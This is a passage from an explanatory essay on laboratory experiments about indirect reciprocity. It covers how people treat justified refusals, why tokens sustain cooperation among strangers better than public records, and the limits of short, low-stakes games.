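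Even this weak use of context gave people the right incentives when giving cost 25 cents. A player who cared only about money did best by helping givers and refusing refusers. Players mostly alternated between the two roles, so each decision affected about one later request. If a player met someone who had given, giving raised the player's own chance of receiving $1.25 next time from 50 to 91 per cent, which was worth about 50 cents. If the player met someone who had refused, giving raised the chance only from 75 to 80 per cent, which was worth about 6 cents. When giving cost 75 cents, the corresponding gains were about 47 cents and 21 cents, both less than the cost, so a selfish player did best by never giving. These figures are rough, especially for refusals at the lower cost, which were rare.

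Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, let people choose whether to look up the context of others' past decisions. The 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A giver could give up 200 points so that a receiver got 250. Givers saw the receiver's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups they could also look up what the receiver had known about the other person when making one of those decisions.

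Givers used this option in about a third of cases, mostly to find out about refusals, which accounted for 62.5 per cent of requests when they were free and 87.5 per cent when each cost 5 points. The odds that a receiver got help were about 16 times lower if the person they had refused had a perfect record of giving than if that person had never given. The context of a gift changed the odds by a factor of less than three.

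This is the clearest evidence that people excuse justified refusals, but it comes from givers who chose to ask about the context, and they may care about it more than most. Many other participants considered only whether the receiver had helped. Groups with free access to the context gave 60 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent where it cost points and 48 per cent where it was unavailable, but these differences may be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues cite two further experiments, both from 2020, in which people did not distinguish between justified and unjustified refusals.

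The results may conflict partly because people judge in different ways. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) drop the usual assumption that everyone shares one rule. In their model, a person can consider both what someone did last time and what that person's previous partner had done before, which allows 16 strategies. In every stable equilibrium with cooperation, several strategies coexist, and some people consider what the previous partner had done. One important strategy is to help everyone except those who refused a helper. In an experiment, more than three quarters of participants chose one of the four strategies the model predicts, and the mix changed with the cost of helping as predicted.

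Some real communities have agreed in advance on when cheating is excused. Bolton and colleagues describe the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, whom the economic historian Avner Greif studied. These merchants relied on agents overseas and wrote to each other about the agents' conduct. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded as a merchant, other agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations. Participants in the experiments had no chance to agree on such a rule.

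### Tokens among strangers

With tokens, people do not need to judge whether a refusal was justified, because someone who cannot pay is not owed help. In 2013 the economists Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni tested whether this makes it easier for strangers to help each other. Participants repeatedly had the chance to help an anonymous partner, who changed over time. Without tokens, they helped less in larger groups, even though the gains from helping and what people could observe did not vary with group size.

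The researchers then introduced tokens that were worth nothing in themselves. Participants began to hand over a token when someone helped them and to demand one before helping. With tokens, they helped about as often in large groups as in small ones. In theory, the threat of contagion was enough to sustain full cooperation without tokens in every group, but it required participants to trust everyone else to keep helping, which was harder in a large group.

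People may choose tokens even when gifts could make them better off. In 2014 the economists John Duffy and Daniela Puzzello studied groups that could trade for tokens or give to each other. Some of the equilibria with gifts were better for everyone than the one with tokens, but participants used the tokens. In other sessions participants could only give, and they did worse than those who had tokens. Duffy and Puzzello suggest that tokens help people to coordinate, because a group that relies on giving has to settle on one of many possible patterns, while a token makes it obvious what each person should do.

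Kocherlakota showed that, in theory, a complete record of past conduct can do everything that tokens do. Bigoni, Camera and Casari tested this in 2020 by comparing groups that had tokens with groups that had a public record, and found that the record sustained cooperation less well. One reason may be that a record is useful only if people agree on how to respond to it, and the experiments on justified refusals suggest that they do not. If Ann sees from the record that Ben refused two people, she still has to decide whether he was right to, and others may disagree with her. In a group that uses tokens, everyone who follows the practice refuses Ben if he has none.

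### Short games that nobody can leave

People helped even when they knew which round was last, although theory predicts that they wouldn't help at all. They did help less towards the end. In 10 of the 12 sessions that Bolton and colleagues ran, giving was lowest in the final round. Engelmann and Fischbacher saw it fall only in the last two of 80 rounds, mostly among those who gave mainly for their reputation. Participants seem to look only a few steps ahead, so they may treat an afternoon of games as if it had no end. It is less clear what they would do if they had years to learn that refusing leaves them better off. The matches in the experiment by Degan and colleagues were also far too short to test whether favour balances spread out over time.

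The stakes were small too. Participants in London earned about £10 on average, and those in Zurich about 29 Swiss francs. When Bolton and colleagues raised the cost of giving from 25 to 75 cents, the rate of giving without information fell from 75 to 19 per cent. Rates of giving at such prices are therefore weak evidence of whether people would lend a cow or look after a neighbour's children for a week.

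In most of these experiments, the researchers also decided who met whom and kept accurate records of what everyone had done. Members of a babysitting circle have to do this themselves, and they can argue about it, bring in new members or drop someone who never helps. They can also leave, whereas a laboratory participant who met only refusals usually had to stay in the same group until the last round.
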